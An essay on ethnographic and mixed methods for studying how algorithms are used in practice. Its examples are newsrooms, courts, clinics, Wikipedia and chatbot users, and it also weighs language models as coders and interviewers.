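Much of this tracing would probably still be needed if the code were published. *Seeing without knowing*, by Ananny and Kate Crawford, sets out ten limitations of the ideal that seeing a system is enough to understand and govern it. For example, disclosure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it, and a large volume of documents can hide the important ones. Ananny and Crawford recommend looking across a system, at the relations among its people and machines, as well as inside it.

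Neyland's luggage rule is a good illustration because he prints it in full and readers can follow it without training. But nobody could tell from the rule that the software would classify a wall as luggage, or that updating the map of the building would become part of someone's job.

This argument against relying on the code alone does not justify secrecy. Google's records could probably have shown why Grindr appeared beside Sex Offender Search, and studying the wider system from outside could not replace them. For the luggage system, the most useful disclosure would be the test footage marked with the software's classifications, along with the number of alerts that operators dismissed.

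Someone also has to be able to use what a company discloses. *Transparent to whom* (2018) treats algorithms as socio-technical assemblages and concludes that holding them accountable requires a critical audience. With a surveillance system, a computer scientist could check how the software calculates distance, and a security guard would know which alerts waste time. A passenger might be the first to object to the route reconstruction, but passengers were not at the meetings where the partners agreed to add it.

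## Observing how algorithms are used and interpreted

Designers decide what a system displays, but they have much less control over how people act on it. *Primary Care Doctors' Perspectives and Experiences*, which draws on interviews and group discussions, describes software that sorts chest X-rays into normal and abnormal before a radiologist reports on them. Doctors could send patients home faster when the software labelled an X-ray normal, but some preferred to wait for the radiologist when it labelled one abnormal. The software's threshold prioritised sensitivity, so it missed little disease but raised more false alarms, and doctors had noticed that it tended to "overcall certain things".

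A design document could give that exact threshold, but nobody could work out from the threshold that the patients who saved the most time might be those with nothing wrong. The doctors were giving impressions rather than measured waiting times, though their reason is specific enough to check.

Christin's *Algorithms in practice* compares web journalism with criminal justice and calls the gap between a tool's intended and actual effects "decoupling". She found it in both fields, where people resisted unwelcome tools by dragging their feet, gaming the numbers or openly criticising the tools. Use can also change over time. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) cites an evaluation from Kentucky, where judges' use of risk scores rose sharply, then fell equally sharply as officials' support waned.

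Developers sometimes know that they can't settle these matters on paper. *Before Deployment* (Nielsen, Børsen and Knudsen, 2026) follows Apollo, software that analyses brain scans, through five years of planning and pilots at a Danish hospital. The partners agreed that its output should help staff prioritise scans but should not count as a diagnosis. They still had to negotiate when the output would appear, on which screen, and who was supposed to notice it. Nielsen observed about 60 hours of this work, and for part of the time she was a project manager at the company that makes Apollo. Her fieldwork ended before routine use, so it records what people expected to do with alerts. Further fieldwork would be needed to find out whether radiographers look at them on a busy night.

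### Refraction in two newsrooms

Christin's first strategy for studying a tool in use is algorithmic refraction, named after the way light changes direction as it passes from one medium into another. In a workplace, the researcher observes how the tool's meaning changes as its output reaches people with different jobs and loyalties.

The fieldworker studies the organisation before the software. She finds out who gives orders, who answers for the budget and what each group is proud of. Then she picks an output that everyone can see, and records what each group says about it and does after seeing it. If the reactions follow divisions that existed before the tool arrived, the organisation probably explains much of the difference. Repeating the exercise at another site with a similar tool helps to show which reactions are specific to one site.

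Christin studied how journalists use and interpret web traffic figures. Print journalists knew little about which articles people read, but analytics software shows, minute by minute, how many people are reading each article, how long they stay and how they found it. For *Metrics at Work* (Christin, 2020), she spent four years in American and French web newsrooms and interviewed more than a hundred journalists. As she describes in an LSE blog post (Christin, 2015), she shadowed journalists and editors in New York and Paris, listened to their remarks about traffic, followed their exchanges on Twitter and interviewed them repeatedly.

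According to The Society Pages, editors at the New York website relied heavily on the figures and often set traffic goals, while staff writers paid less attention to the figures and did not let them affect how they saw themselves as professionals. In Paris, editors gave the figures less weight and sometimes said that relying on them too much got in the way of good journalism, but writers watched the popularity of their own articles closely. Some writers said that a high or low number affected their mood or what they chose to report.

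Christin draws on several newsroom ethnographies to explain such differences. The division of labour matters, because writers can ignore traffic more easily if maximising it is an editor's job. A news organisation's prestige affects how well its journalists can protect ambitious work that few people read. Journalists who regard readers as a public may treat clicks as a kind of democratic feedback, while others dismiss them as "vanity metrics" or a sign of market pressure. Christin traces the contrast between New York and Paris to the different histories and norms of American and French journalism.

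There is strong evidence that people can interpret the same number differently. Editors and writers at the same website disagreed about the same figures, so the software can't explain their disagreement. The national explanation is harder to establish from two websites, because they may also have differed in their owners, finances and staff. Her book helps by covering more newsrooms.

It is also hard to say what the software itself changed. Christin told Stanford News (2018) that clicks had altered the hierarchy among journalists, because editors could now compare articles that had never been comparable. This is plausible, but the click figures came with the move online, when advertising income also began to depend on traffic. A newsroom could have felt that pressure from a monthly sales report alone. Ideally, a researcher would find a newsroom that switched off its live figures for a few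 weeks while keeping the same advertisers.

Studying algorithms through refraction also has a built-in bias. Christin likens algorithms to prisms that reveal an organisation's existing priorities, and fieldworkers who look for old divisions will usually find some. Fieldworkers should therefore also note reactions that cut across those divisions, such as an editor and a writer who both start checking the figures before breakfast.

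### Comparing the police with the courts

In Christin's second strategy, algorithmic comparison, the researcher compares one tool with another to find what is particular about it. The researcher chooses two settings that share something important, records the same features in each, and asks which differences could explain how people use the tools.

Brayne and Christin's *Technologies of Crime Prediction* compares fieldwork from a large urban police department and a midsized criminal court in the United States. Both institutions used crime-prediction software, and in both the users were professionals accustomed to relying on their own judgment. The table summarises the comparison, mostly from Christin's later account.

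| Feature | Police department | Criminal court |
|---|---|---|
| What the software predicts | Which places and people are likely to be involved in crime | How likely a defendant is to reoffend |
| Main function | Wide data collection, including data about the officers themselves | Sorting defendants into risk categories, to match them with jail or rehabilitation places |
| What staff feared | Closer surveillance by managers, loss of skill, replacement | The same |
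| How opaque staff found it | Not particularly | Often deeply mysterious |
| Structure of the organisation | Very hierarchical | Fragmented, especially where judges are elected |
| How the organisation applied it | More strictly | Less strictly, so judges kept more discretion |

Staff in both places resisted through foot-dragging and by obscuring data. Brayne and Christin conclude that the software moved discretion to less visible parts of the organisation rather than removing it. For example, Esthappan reviews research showing that some court officers adjust the information they enter until the software produces the score they think a defendant deserves. The judge then sees the score with no sign that an officer's judgment shaped it.

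The similarities are more persuasive than the differences. Two different tools provoked the same fears, so the fears probably come more from professionals expecting managers to use numbers against them than from the details of either tool. The differences are much harder to explain because so many things vary at once. Police officers may have followed predictions more strictly because their superiors could order them to, or because it is easier to act on a map of likely burglaries than on a score for a defendant in court. Christin thinks the organisations amplified differences between the tools, which is reasonable, but a comparison of two cases can't show by how much. It would help to study one kind of risk score in both a court and a probation service with a stricter chain of command.

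Christin's further claim that comparison can shed light on a tool's inner workings, however secret, is too strong, at least for these cases. Esthappan notes that the most common pretrial tools apply regression, a standard statistical method, to inputs that the developers select in advance. These tools are fairly simple by the standards of machine learning, so a judge who finds one mysterious probably does so because nobody has explained it or because the vendor keeps the weights secret. Perceived opacity is therefore good evidence about a judge's training and position but not about how the program calculates.

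The police column also describes a particular period. *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing* reports that in spring 2020 Los Angeles ended its decade-long experiment with PredPol, which forecast where property crimes would occur. Santa Cruz banned predictive policing that June, and Oakland did so in January 2021.

### From a score to a ruling

An observer can also follow a single output until somebody acts on it. Pretrial hearings suit this well because they have a fixed order. In a few minutes, a judge decides whether a person who has just been arrested will wait for trial in jail or at home. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges in four large American criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and describes the route a score takes in a felony case:

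1. A pretrial officer checks the defendant's background, interviews the defendant and enters the answers in the software.
2. The software compares the case with hundreds of thousands of earlier ones and produces scores for the risks of flight and rearrest. Depending on the tool, a score may be a category such as "high", a number on a scale or a probability.
3. The officer presents the score at the hearing and explains it if necessary.
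4. The prosecutor and the public defender summarise the evidence and recommend an outcome.
5. The judge discusses the relevant factors aloud and then orders detention, release with conditions such as a cash bond or electronic monitoring, or release without them.

Court staff most often estimated that a hearing lasts five minutes. An observer in the public seats can hear the reasons a judge gives but can't ask about unstated ones, so Esthappan relied mainly on interviews. Esthappan also observed one of the courts for 50 hours and interviewed 46 pretrial officers, prosecutors and public defenders.

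The judges used the scores selectively to justify punitive decisions that eased the pressures on them. They had to get through a heavy caseload, protect the public while imposing the least restrictive conditions, and follow the law under public scrutiny. Suppose a judge detains one defendant and cites their score of 5 out of 6. The judge then detains another defendant, who has a score of 2 but faces an alarming charge, and cites only the charge. An observer who noted the score only when a judge mentioned it would conclude that scores decide cases. Hearings in which the score goes unmentioned matter just as much, so the fieldworker has to record those scores too.

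Surveys have a similar weakness. In one that Esthappan cites, 79% of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendation. Many of them might have decided the same way without it.

Esthappan's study explains well what a score is useful for in a courtroom, and those uses come largely from the court's caseload, law and politics. The study can't show how many defendants would have been released without the software. The four courts also differed in region, politics and choice of tool, which broadens the findings but makes it hard to attribute a difference between two courts to any one of these factors.

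### An answer in the consulting room

Clinicians have more freedom than judges over whether to look at an algorithm's output. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* examines AI Consult, a generative AI tool built into the patient records of Penda Health, a group of clinics in Kenya. The researchers held seven sessions in which users mapped their steps through a consultation, then checked the map with a focus group.

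After gathering the initial information, a clinician decides whether to use AI Consult. Clinicians may skip it if the case looks familiar, but they open it if they are unsure. They then pick a prompt, usually choosing between a comprehensive answer and a summary. By the end of the study, almost everybody chose the summary. Clinicians draw on their knowledge and experience to decide whether to follow or bypass the recommendations.

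Clinicians mainly consulted the tool about difficult cases, so a simple comparison of results would be misleading. Those patients might do worse than the rest even if the tool's advice was excellent. The map also combines several people's accounts into a typical route, which can leave out unusual conditions such as the afternoon when the waiting room was full. To trace how a clinician used a particular answer, a researcher would match the tool's log with the prescription and ask the clinician about it the same day. The shift to shorter answers probably had more to do with the pace of work than with the answers' quality, though tedious longer answers would have had the same effect.

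A randomised trial separates a tool's effects from those of its setting much better. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) ran one with a child protection agency (N = 4,681), in which an algorithm supported workers in real time as they decided which reports to investigate. With this support, workers directed more investigations towards children at greater risk of harm, but did not follow the predictions mechanically. Because the support was randomised, the same managers, rules and workloads applied with and without it, so the difference is very likely due to the tool.

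That result still covers the tool in only one agency. In another, workers might be too busy to do anything except follow the number, or managers might punish them for departing from it. Grimon and Mills also estimate that people and the algorithm together would do better than the algorithm alone, in both efficiency and equity. It is therefore important to know what workers saw in the cases where they overrode the prediction, and an observer sitting beside them would be well placed to find out.

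### What users believe about a system

People who can't see how a system works usually form a theory of it anyway. Media scholar Taina Bucher uses the term "algorithmic imaginary" for how people think algorithms work, what they think algorithms should be, and what these ideas lead them to do. Other researchers speak of folk theories. Researchers study these ideas partly for a practical reason, which is that a delivery driver or a nurse acts on what they believe the software does, regardless of what its developers know.

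Asking people directly what they believe about an algorithm can bias their answers, because a question like "How do you think the algorithm chooses your posts?" reveals that an algorithm chooses them. For *The algorithmic imaginary* (2017), Bucher avoided this problem by finding people who had already mentioned Facebook's algorithm on Twitter. She drew on their tweets and on interviews with 25 users. Her method captures beliefs that people formed on their own, but it misses anyone who never noticed an algorithm.

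Motahhare Eslami and colleagues (2015) invited 40 Facebook users to a laboratory and showed them all their friends' posts beside the ones Facebook had selected for their feed. Twenty-five had not known that Facebook selected posts at all. Some had assumed that when a friend's posts were missing, the friend had decided to exclude them.

A mistake like that can affect the feed. Suppose a woman wrongly believes that an old friend is hiding posts from her, so she feels hurt and stops commenting on the few she still sees. If the software ranks posts partly by past interaction, it now has less evidence of a friendship and shows her even fewer of the friend's posts. The feed then increasingly looks as if her belief were true. The same can happen on Seaver's dating website, whose users act on their guesses about the matching.

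A false belief about an algorithm changes the system's inputs only when it leads people to produce different data of a kind the system uses. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* describes a hospital system that warned staff about sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. One nurse wrongly believed that it searched medical records for keywords. If she had worded her notes differently as a result, the records would have changed but the warnings would not. False beliefs can also do harm without changing the inputs. A doctor at the hospital advised colleagues to trust the system because it was probably smarter than they were, and such advice could discourage them from questioning a bad warning. The project team changed its training and documentation after hearing from nurses.

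Teachers can draw out students' theories about an algorithm by asking them to explain one output in detail. *Repairing what's not broken* describes an exercise in which media students each choose a personalised item, such as an advertisement or a suggested video. They write down why they think they received it, how it works and whom it might harm, and then draft a manual for repairing the system. One student, Irene, chose an Instagram advertisement offering $200,000 to egg donors. Instagram explained that she was shown it because she was a woman aged 18 to 25 in the San Francisco Bay Area. Irene thought such advertisements prey on young women who need money quickly, especially students with loans.

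Her theory may be right about the advertiser's motives, but the evidence does not show that the system had information about her finances. Anyone looking for egg donors would target young women regardless of their finances. The exercise also starts from the premise that algorithms are always broken, and the students were writing for the teachers who had told them so. It is a good way to learn how people reason about an advertisement with some guidance, but is less reliable for learning what they thought when they first saw it.

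A review of Sarah Brayne's book on police technology, published by LSE (2020), suggests that users' folk theories can reveal as much about software as its technical specifications. This can be true when the question is how officers use the software and justify using it, but the nurse's theory about keywords would have badly misled anyone who wanted to know how the sepsis system worked.

### Six months with a language model

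People write prompts for a language model according to what they think works, so their theories directly shape its input. Tobias, a master's student in public policy, liked to add the sentence "this is very important for my work". He admitted that he found it difficult to tell whether this improved the answers, but it made him feel he had put in enough effort.

Tobias took part in the inquiry that Alcaras and Ricci presented in *Studying LLMs-in-use* in 2026. They designed it for 32 people in four groups of eight: two groups of students, one of artists and cultural workers, and one of civil servants. Members of a group met regularly over about six months in a research studio away from their workplaces. They annotated their past conversations with chatbots, gave identical prompts to different models and drew diagrams of how they had pursued a particular goal. *Configuration Work* reports findings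 from the first group, eight students at Sciences Po in Paris who were also doing internships, consulting or research. The material consisted of 30 hours of recorded meetings, 8 hours of interviews, 400 pages of notes and more than 600 conversations. The researchers then showed the students a draft and let them dispute it.

Alcaras and Ricci argue that a general-purpose chatbot becomes useful in a particular job only when the person using it does a good deal of extra work. Alice, who was training in law, had to break up what felt to her like a single task, because the model's answers became muddled when she gave it the big picture. Constance, an economist, found that too much context made the answers worse, so she started a separate chat for each question. The students spent less time writing but more time reading, because they had to look for errors in text that sounded professional. Nobody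 in the group enjoyed prompting. Camille, another law student, compared the model unfavourably to an intern, who would revise an email five times without being told.

The least expected finding is that some users found working with the model boring. Guillaume, an intern in urban planning, said the tasks he gave the model had not bored him before, and that using it "creates the boredom". Constance felt she had become "just an interface" for code that already existed, whereas each success had felt like an event when she was learning to program. Alcaras and Ricci suggest that the chat window is partly responsible, because it reduces many different activities to copying, pasting and checking.

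That may be true, but the study can't separate this effect from others. Internship tasks often become duller after six months, and having to examine their own prompts in regular meetings might make anybody tired of them. No one in the group did similar work without a chatbot. All eight attended the same elite institution, and the researchers paid them and supplied their accounts. Giving one prompt to several models shows which differences come from the model, and the range of jobs gives some idea of what depends on the profession. Alcaras and Ricci say that material from two later groups supports their analysis, and they don't claim that every worker will have these experiences.

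The studio was best for finding uses that researchers would not have understood from an employer or a log. Charlotte, who had interned at international agencies, was anxious about telephone calls in English, her second language, and asked ChatGPT for a short script before making them. She hardly ever looked at the script during the call. Having it there was enough to make her feel prepared, and she would have felt guilty about spending the time to write it herself. An analyst who saw the request and the script in her conversation history could reasonably have counted them as help with business communication.

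## From field material to explanation

Charlotte's telephone scripts show that at least one person uses a chatbot to feel prepared for a call, but not how many people do or whether her calls went any better. Researchers make four kinds of claim from field material, and evidence that settles one kind may be no use for another. The examples in this table come from Wikipedia's treatment of new editors.

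| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A practice exists | An administrator deletes an article minutes after its creation | One well-documented case |
| It works by a particular mechanism | Newcomers get no reply when they ask about a rejected edit, so they give up | Observation of each step in order, and cases where a step is missing |
| It caused an outcome | Rejection drove good newcomers away | A comparison with what would have happened without it |
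| It is common | Most nominations for deletion come within ten minutes | A full count or a random sample |

Ethnographers are best placed to make the first two kinds of claim. They can unintentionally make the other kinds just by changing the grammar, as when "the reviewer skipped the test" in their notes becomes "reviewers skip tests" in the article.

### Working through the notes

Suppose a fieldworker spends two months with a team that reviews changes written by coding agents. She notes that at 16:40 a reviewer approved a 900-line change in two minutes and said that the tests had passed. She begins qualitative coding by labeling the passage "quick approval" and "trust in tests". These labels are inductive because she took them from the notes. Labels from an existing list, such as the teamwork model that Stray and colleagues used, are deductive.

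She then compares the quick approvals with the slow ones. Nearly all the quick ones had passing tests, so she drafts a claim that reviewers skip reading the change when the tests pass. She looks for counter-cases and finds a reviewer who spent an hour on a change with passing tests because it affected customers' payments. She narrows the claim to say that reviewers skip the reading when the tests pass and a mistake would be easy to undo. She can test this version by checking whether the next change to the payment code gets a slow review, even late on a Friday.

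She should also show the episodes to the people in them. The first reviewer may reply that he had read all 900 lines on the train that morning, in which case she has to drop the episode. People are good at correcting such facts but less reliable about their own motives, and they may reject an unflattering account that is true, so she records their objections and weighs them against her notes.

According to Christin, ethnographers with a clear question use "theoretical sampling", seeking out people and cases that differ as much as possible on the point that interests them. Here that might mean the newest reviewer, a colleague who dislikes coding agents, and a team with hardly any tests. When the same situations and remarks keep coming back despite this effort, the fieldwork has reached saturation and the ethnographer can stop.

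### The chance of missing something

Observations can also repeat because the fieldworker has looked in too few places. Suppose that one reviewer in ten keeps a private list of files that no agent may touch. The chance that 17 randomly chosen reviewers all have no such list is 0.9¹⁷, or about 17%. In general, if a practice occurs in a share *p* of cases, the chance of missing it in *n* independent observations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To bring that chance below 5%, the fieldworker would need 29 reviewers. If only one reviewer in twenty kept a list, she would have a 42% chance of missing the practice with 17.

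The formula multiplies the probabilities, which is valid only if the observations are independent. Members of a team copy one another, answer to the same manager and use the same tools. In the extreme case, either everyone on a team keeps a list or nobody does. Seventeen reviewers from one team then amount to a single observation, and the chance of missing the practice is 90%. If the 17 came from five teams, it would be 59%. Real teams fall between this extreme and full independence. In a third month with the same team, the fieldworker would therefore learn more about how its reviews work but little about what other teams do. The formula also assumes that she would recognise any list a reviewer kept, which is optimistic for something private.

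*Large-Scale Qualitative Research with AI* (Lahlou, Caicedo and colleagues, 2026) cites the sociologist Mario Small's objection that asking "how many cases do I need?" applies survey logic to work that follows a different logic. He is right about studies of how a practice works, where one revealing case can be worth more than fifty uninformative ones. But a researcher who writes that nobody kept such a list, and expects readers to apply this beyond the team, is making a claim about frequency, so the calculation applies even if the study doesn't look like a survey.

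### When two analysts disagree

Another analyst might have labelled the same notes differently. Suppose two analysts decide whether each of 100 passages shows trust in tests. The first applies the label to 75 passages and the second to 70. Both apply it to 65 and neither applies it to 20, so they agree on 85% of the passages.

Some of that agreement would occur even if they applied their labels at random. Both would apply the label to 0.75 × 0.70 = 52.5% of passages and both would withhold it from 0.25 × 0.30 = 7.5%, which makes 60% in all. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining 40% they achieved:

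κ = (0.85 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.625

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the figure considerably. In *Large language models struggle with ethnographic text annotation* (Goodall, Shilton and colleagues, 2026), two people recorded whether descriptions of rituals mentioned synchronised behaviour such as marching. They agreed 89% of the time, but their average kappa was 0.57. A low figure doesn't always mean the analysts were careless. In *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026), two people rated whether interview answers were on topic and gave exactly the same score 93% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure, was 0.37 because almost every answer got the top score, so chance alone would have produced most of the agreement.

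Many interpretive researchers think they shouldn't aim for such agreement. Beltoft and Galke (2025), in *Not Everything That Counts Can Be Counted*, argue that qualitative research does not look for a single objective truth, and that the researcher's perspective is part of the method. A former programmer and a former nurse may notice different things in the same passage, and both may be worth reporting. Analysts who want a high kappa will be tempted to choose shallow labels, such as "mentions tests", that anyone could apply. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) points out that analysts with the same interpretive limitations can agree consistently and still be wrong.

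These are good reasons not to judge an interpretation by its kappa. The agreement checks in the 12-week coding-agent project, for instance, couldn't show whether its categories were the best ones. But a study that reports counts still needs to check agreement. If an article reports that reviewers skipped the reading in 40 of 60 episodes, readers need to know that someone else would have counted roughly 40. For a claim about what passing tests mean to the team, readers learn more from the passages, the counter-cases and the reasons for preferring one reading. Either way, the two analysts should discuss the 15 passages they coded differently, since these often reveal that the label covers two different things.

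### Wikipedia's logs and Wikipedia's customs

Geiger paired his vignettes with statistics from the site's logs. Of the articles nominated for speedy deletion in 2011, editors tagged 70% within ten minutes of their creation, and administrators deleted 25% within the same ten minutes. The speed he experienced was therefore normal for nominated articles, though these figures don't measure what share of all new articles were nominated.

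The logs also don't show why the process is so fast. Geiger traces this to the years from 2004 to 2006, when people often ridiculed Wikipedia and its editors wanted a quicker way to remove bad articles than a seven-day discussion. Editors therefore wanted speed before the software provided it. A designer who knew only the ten-minute figure might try to slow the tools down without expecting veteran editors to object.

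Among Wikipedia newcomers who made good contributions, 25–35% of those who started in 2003–06 were still editing two months later, compared with around 10% for 2007–09 and 5% for 2010. Geiger took these numbers from *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* (Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues, 2012), which sampled 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011. Two researchers and three Wikipedians read each newcomer's first editing session, without seeing the dates, and sorted the newcomers into vandals, people damaging articles for fun, well-meaning people whose edits didn't work, and valuable contributors.

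The five raters agreed poorly on the four categories, so the team merged the categories into two, good and bad newcomers. After that, 93.6% of ratings matched the group's. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, because most newcomers were good. Two raters who each called 80% of newcomers good at random would agree 68% of the time. But the merged categories are reliable enough for the main comparison, which only needs to exclude people who never meant to help.

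Between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of good newcomers who had an edit undone in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%, and the retention of good newcomers fell from 25.6% to 11.7%. Newcomers whose work other editors undid had about 40% lower odds of staying than others who joined at about the same time, after allowing for how much they had edited and whether anyone had sent them a message.

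Halfaker and colleagues found a possible mechanism in how veterans responded after undoing new editors' work. When new editors went to an article's talk page to discuss an undone edit, veterans who had undone it by hand replied 56% of the time in 2010. Veterans who used Huggle, a program for judging edits as fast as possible, replied 7% of the time on average. The logs can't show how newcomers interpreted the silence, though it plausibly put them off. The evidence that tools made rejection worse is also weak for good newcomers. The estimated effect is large but so imprecise that the reduction in their odds of staying could be anywhere from 3% to 99%.

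Several other causes could have contributed:

- Worse newcomers. The share of good newcomers fell from 92% to 80% between early 2005 and early 2006, but then stayed roughly level while retention collapsed. This explanation therefore fails in its simple form. Even so, people who make a clumsy first edit may be less committed than others, and might have left anyway.
- Less to do. Newcomers in 2009 were editing articles four times as long as newcomers in 2004 were, and longer articles are harder to improve.
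- Facebook. The Signpost (2020), Wikipedia's newspaper, notes that the decline began around the time Facebook became hugely popular, but that other wikis peaked later.
- Something else that changed over time. Retention fell from year to year even after the researchers allowed for rejection.

TeBlunthuis, Shaw and Hill, in *Revisiting "The Rise and Decline" in a Population of Peer Production Projects*, repeated much of the analysis on hundreds of wikis hosted by the company Wikia. Although these wikis started at different dates, they showed a similar rise and decline, so Facebook is unlikely to be the main cause. Rejected newcomers were again less likely to stay. TeBlunthuis and colleagues couldn't test the effect of automated tools, which were rare on these wikis. They also couldn't separate good newcomers from bad, because they didn't know many of the subjects or languages. Halfaker's team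 had the local knowledge to do this because it included experienced Wikipedians. Geiger was part of that team, however, so his fieldwork and its statistics are not independent of each other.

Experiments give better evidence about causes. *Increasing Participation in Peer Production Communities with the Newcomer Homepage* (2023) describes a controlled experiment in 27 non-English Wikipedias that tested a home page suggesting tasks to newcomers. According to *Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?* (2026), the experiment covered 244,060 people. The home page slightly increased the share who made a first edit but didn't change retention, so finding something to do was probably not the main obstacle to staying, at least in those communities. Veterans could still reject edits as before, so the experiment didn't test the effect of rejection.

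Stricter control doesn't always seem to discourage newcomers. *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (2022) examined 17 Wikipedias that introduced a system for checking certain edits before readers could see them. It found little evidence that the system changed how much first-time registered editors contributed or how good their work was. This may be because waiting for an edit to be approved feels different from having a stranger undo it.

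*Effects of algorithmic flagging on fairness* (2020) uses a design that could help settle the matter. Software on Wikipedia scores edits for likely damage and flags those above a threshold. Edits just above and just below the threshold are almost the same, so if editors undo far more of the flagged ones, the flag is very likely responsible. Flagged edits did get disproportionate attention in the study. A researcher could follow newcomers whose edits fell just on either side of the threshold for two months and count how many stayed. Until somebody does, it is reasonable to conclude that rejection drove away some good newcomers, but that nobody knows how much of the decline it explains.

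### Christin's triangulation

Social scientists usually call it triangulation when they combine several methods or kinds of material to study one thing, as Geiger did. Christin uses "algorithmic triangulation" more narrowly, to mean that ethnographers use algorithms to gather their qualitative material. She thinks this can help them decide when they have seen enough, understand their own position and deal with leaving the field.

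Christin and a colleague studied YouTube "drama" channels, which report on quarrels between YouTube celebrities. They began with online forums and then contacted every relevant creator that YouTube, Twitter and Instagram recommended to them. Through the platforms, they also learned how the creators saw them. Some creators accidentally sent them messages meant for one another. At the end of an interview, one creator revealed that they had been recording it and asked to post it, apparently to distract attention from a racism scandal. The researchers took this as a sign that their university's prestige made them useful. Notifications about new quarrels kept arriving after the interviews ended, and Christin concluded that she and her colleague had never really left the field.

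The method is good for finding people but risky for judging saturation. Recommendation software tends to suggest accounts that resemble those a user already follows. If the same twenty channels keep coming up, the researchers may have found the whole community, or only the part that the software links to them. They could check by starting again from a new account, or by asking creators to name someone nobody recommends. The forums gave Christin's project one source outside the recommendations.

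### Language models as analysts

In *The AI Co-Ethnographer*, Retkowski, Sudmann and Waibel (2025) tested how much of an analyst's work a language model could do. Their system first reads each interview separately and proposes labels. It merges these into one codebook, goes back through every interview to apply each label, then looks for patterns and writes up findings. They ran it with Meta's Llama 3.3 on six interviews, three with women at risk of cardiovascular disease and three with researchers about AI.

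In a test of labelling alone, the model applied a codebook written by people. Experts who didn't know where each label came from judged 77% of the human analysts' labels relevant, against 66% of the model's. The model came close on the health interviews, which followed set questions (76% against the analysts' 81%). It did much worse on the interviews about AI, which were about twice as long (56% against 74%).

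Three experts also scored the model's 151 findings from the interviews about AI. The average was 3.49 out of 5, with the lowest marks for insight. The average is hard to interpret because the experts didn't score any findings written by people. They also disagreed about which findings were insightful, and no two experts' scores correlated above 0.25. Despite its name, the system did no fieldwork and read no field notes.

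Goodall and colleagues set a harder task, asking seven models to record up to 121 features of rituals, such as dancing or psychological discomfort, from 567 ethnographic texts about 73 cultures. They used the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and reaches 1 only if a model finds every feature and reports none that are absent. On the larger of two datasets, the best model scored 0.41. Models did better when the text stated a feature outright than when they had to infer it.

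A single expert had labelled nearly all of that dataset, so some of the models' errors may be reasonable differences of opinion. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so today's best would probably score higher. *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (2026), a review, cites one study in which newer versions agreed more closely with human analysts. It also cites a study in which accuracy fell as documents got longer, which matters a great deal for fieldwork.

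Language models give better results when researchers supply the labels. *Co-Creating Neurorehabilitation Technology Alongside Lived Experience Experts* (2026) reports that Hill and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and a specialised tool with human analysts on focus groups about healthcare. The models were no worse than people at deductive coding but less consistent at inductive analysis, where they had to interpret tone and context. As a sensible precaution, the rehabilitation researchers compared the model's output with independent human analysis for two of their five groups before relying on it for the rest.

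Many studies skip this step. *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?* (2026) criticizes researchers for often using one popular model with its default settings and assuming that it interprets reliably. Goodall and colleagues cite work showing that people can get almost any conclusion from the same data by changing the prompt or the model. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses a language model, called the "AI Anthropologist", to interpret the logs of simulated societies of AI agents. As a safeguard, the researchers developed its instructions on early runs and then kept them fixed.

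### Language models as interviewers

Guven and colleagues randomly assigned university students to a typed interview with either a person or a small language model about times when they had needed help with their studies. The researchers analysed 41 interviews. On average, the model-led interviews contained more than twice as many questions and collected about 65% more text in a similar time. Answers were almost always on topic in both groups, and the researchers detected no difference in how specific the answers were.

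The study was too small to show that the model and the human interviewers were equally good, since the true difference in specificity could be as large as three quarters of a point on a five-point scale. Only students who talked to the model skipped questions. The researchers discarded all four of the model's interviews from the first day, when it malfunctioned and repeated itself. Typing probably held back the human interviewers, who couldn't hear a hesitation or let a silence last, and they were trained students rather than experts. *AInterviewer* (2026), which presents the software, says the results by no means show that it can replace expert interviewers. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) similarly recommends such systems for short, focused, low-risk interviews.

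That seems right for now. A model could ask a thousand engineers how they review code, which no ethnographer could do. But some of Seaver's interviewees opened up only after several conversations, and a single typed session about schoolwork doesn't test whether a model could get people to open up over time.

### Whether a model can interpret

Beltoft and Galke say that a language model draws on countless people's writing but has no point of view of its own in the sense that matters to qualitative research, so readers can't ask how its position shaped what it found. They also warn against using models in place of participants, since a model has no lived experience. They want software built for interpretive work, with open models and better privacy, rather than for researchers to avoid AI, because many already use ChatGPT and then apologise for it in the limitations section.

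Lahlou and colleagues are more optimistic. They recorded 686 cases of organisations in the food systems of 31 countries, which produced 12.6 million words of transcript, and they use AI to manage this material. They argue that researchers can form a hypothesis on a few cases and test it on hundreds. This would help researchers estimate how common something is, which small field studies do badly. They plan to report the results of their analysis separately, so their case for interpretation at this scale is still mostly untested.

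A researcher who adopts a model's reading has to defend it as her own, so the model's lack of a standpoint is a weaker objection than it seems. A bigger problem is that the model lacks context the fieldworker has. Suppose a transcript contains the words "fine, ship it". The fieldworker knows that the speaker lost the same argument the week before and was being sarcastic. A model can take this into account only if she wrote it down, and she is most likely to leave out whatever seemed obvious.

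Models are therefore most useful where she can easily check their work. She could give one all her notes and ask for every passage that contradicts her claim about passing tests. She would need only a minute to read and reject a bad suggestion, and a good one might save her from publishing a mistake. If the model finds nothing, though, she still has to look for counter-cases herself.

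## Using field evidence in audits and AI evaluation

Evaluators seldom use field notes to decide whether an AI system is accurate, fair or safe. Most rely on benchmarks, input-output audits or document-based audits.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so evaluators can give many models the same test. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks for generative AI score single questions and answers. These benchmarks measure a system's immediate output (first-order effects) but not the longer-term results of people using it (second-order effects). An input-output audit, like ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS, compares a system's outputs for many inputs. In a document-based audit, the auditor checks whether an organisation follows a set of rules by reading its policies and records and interviewing its managers.

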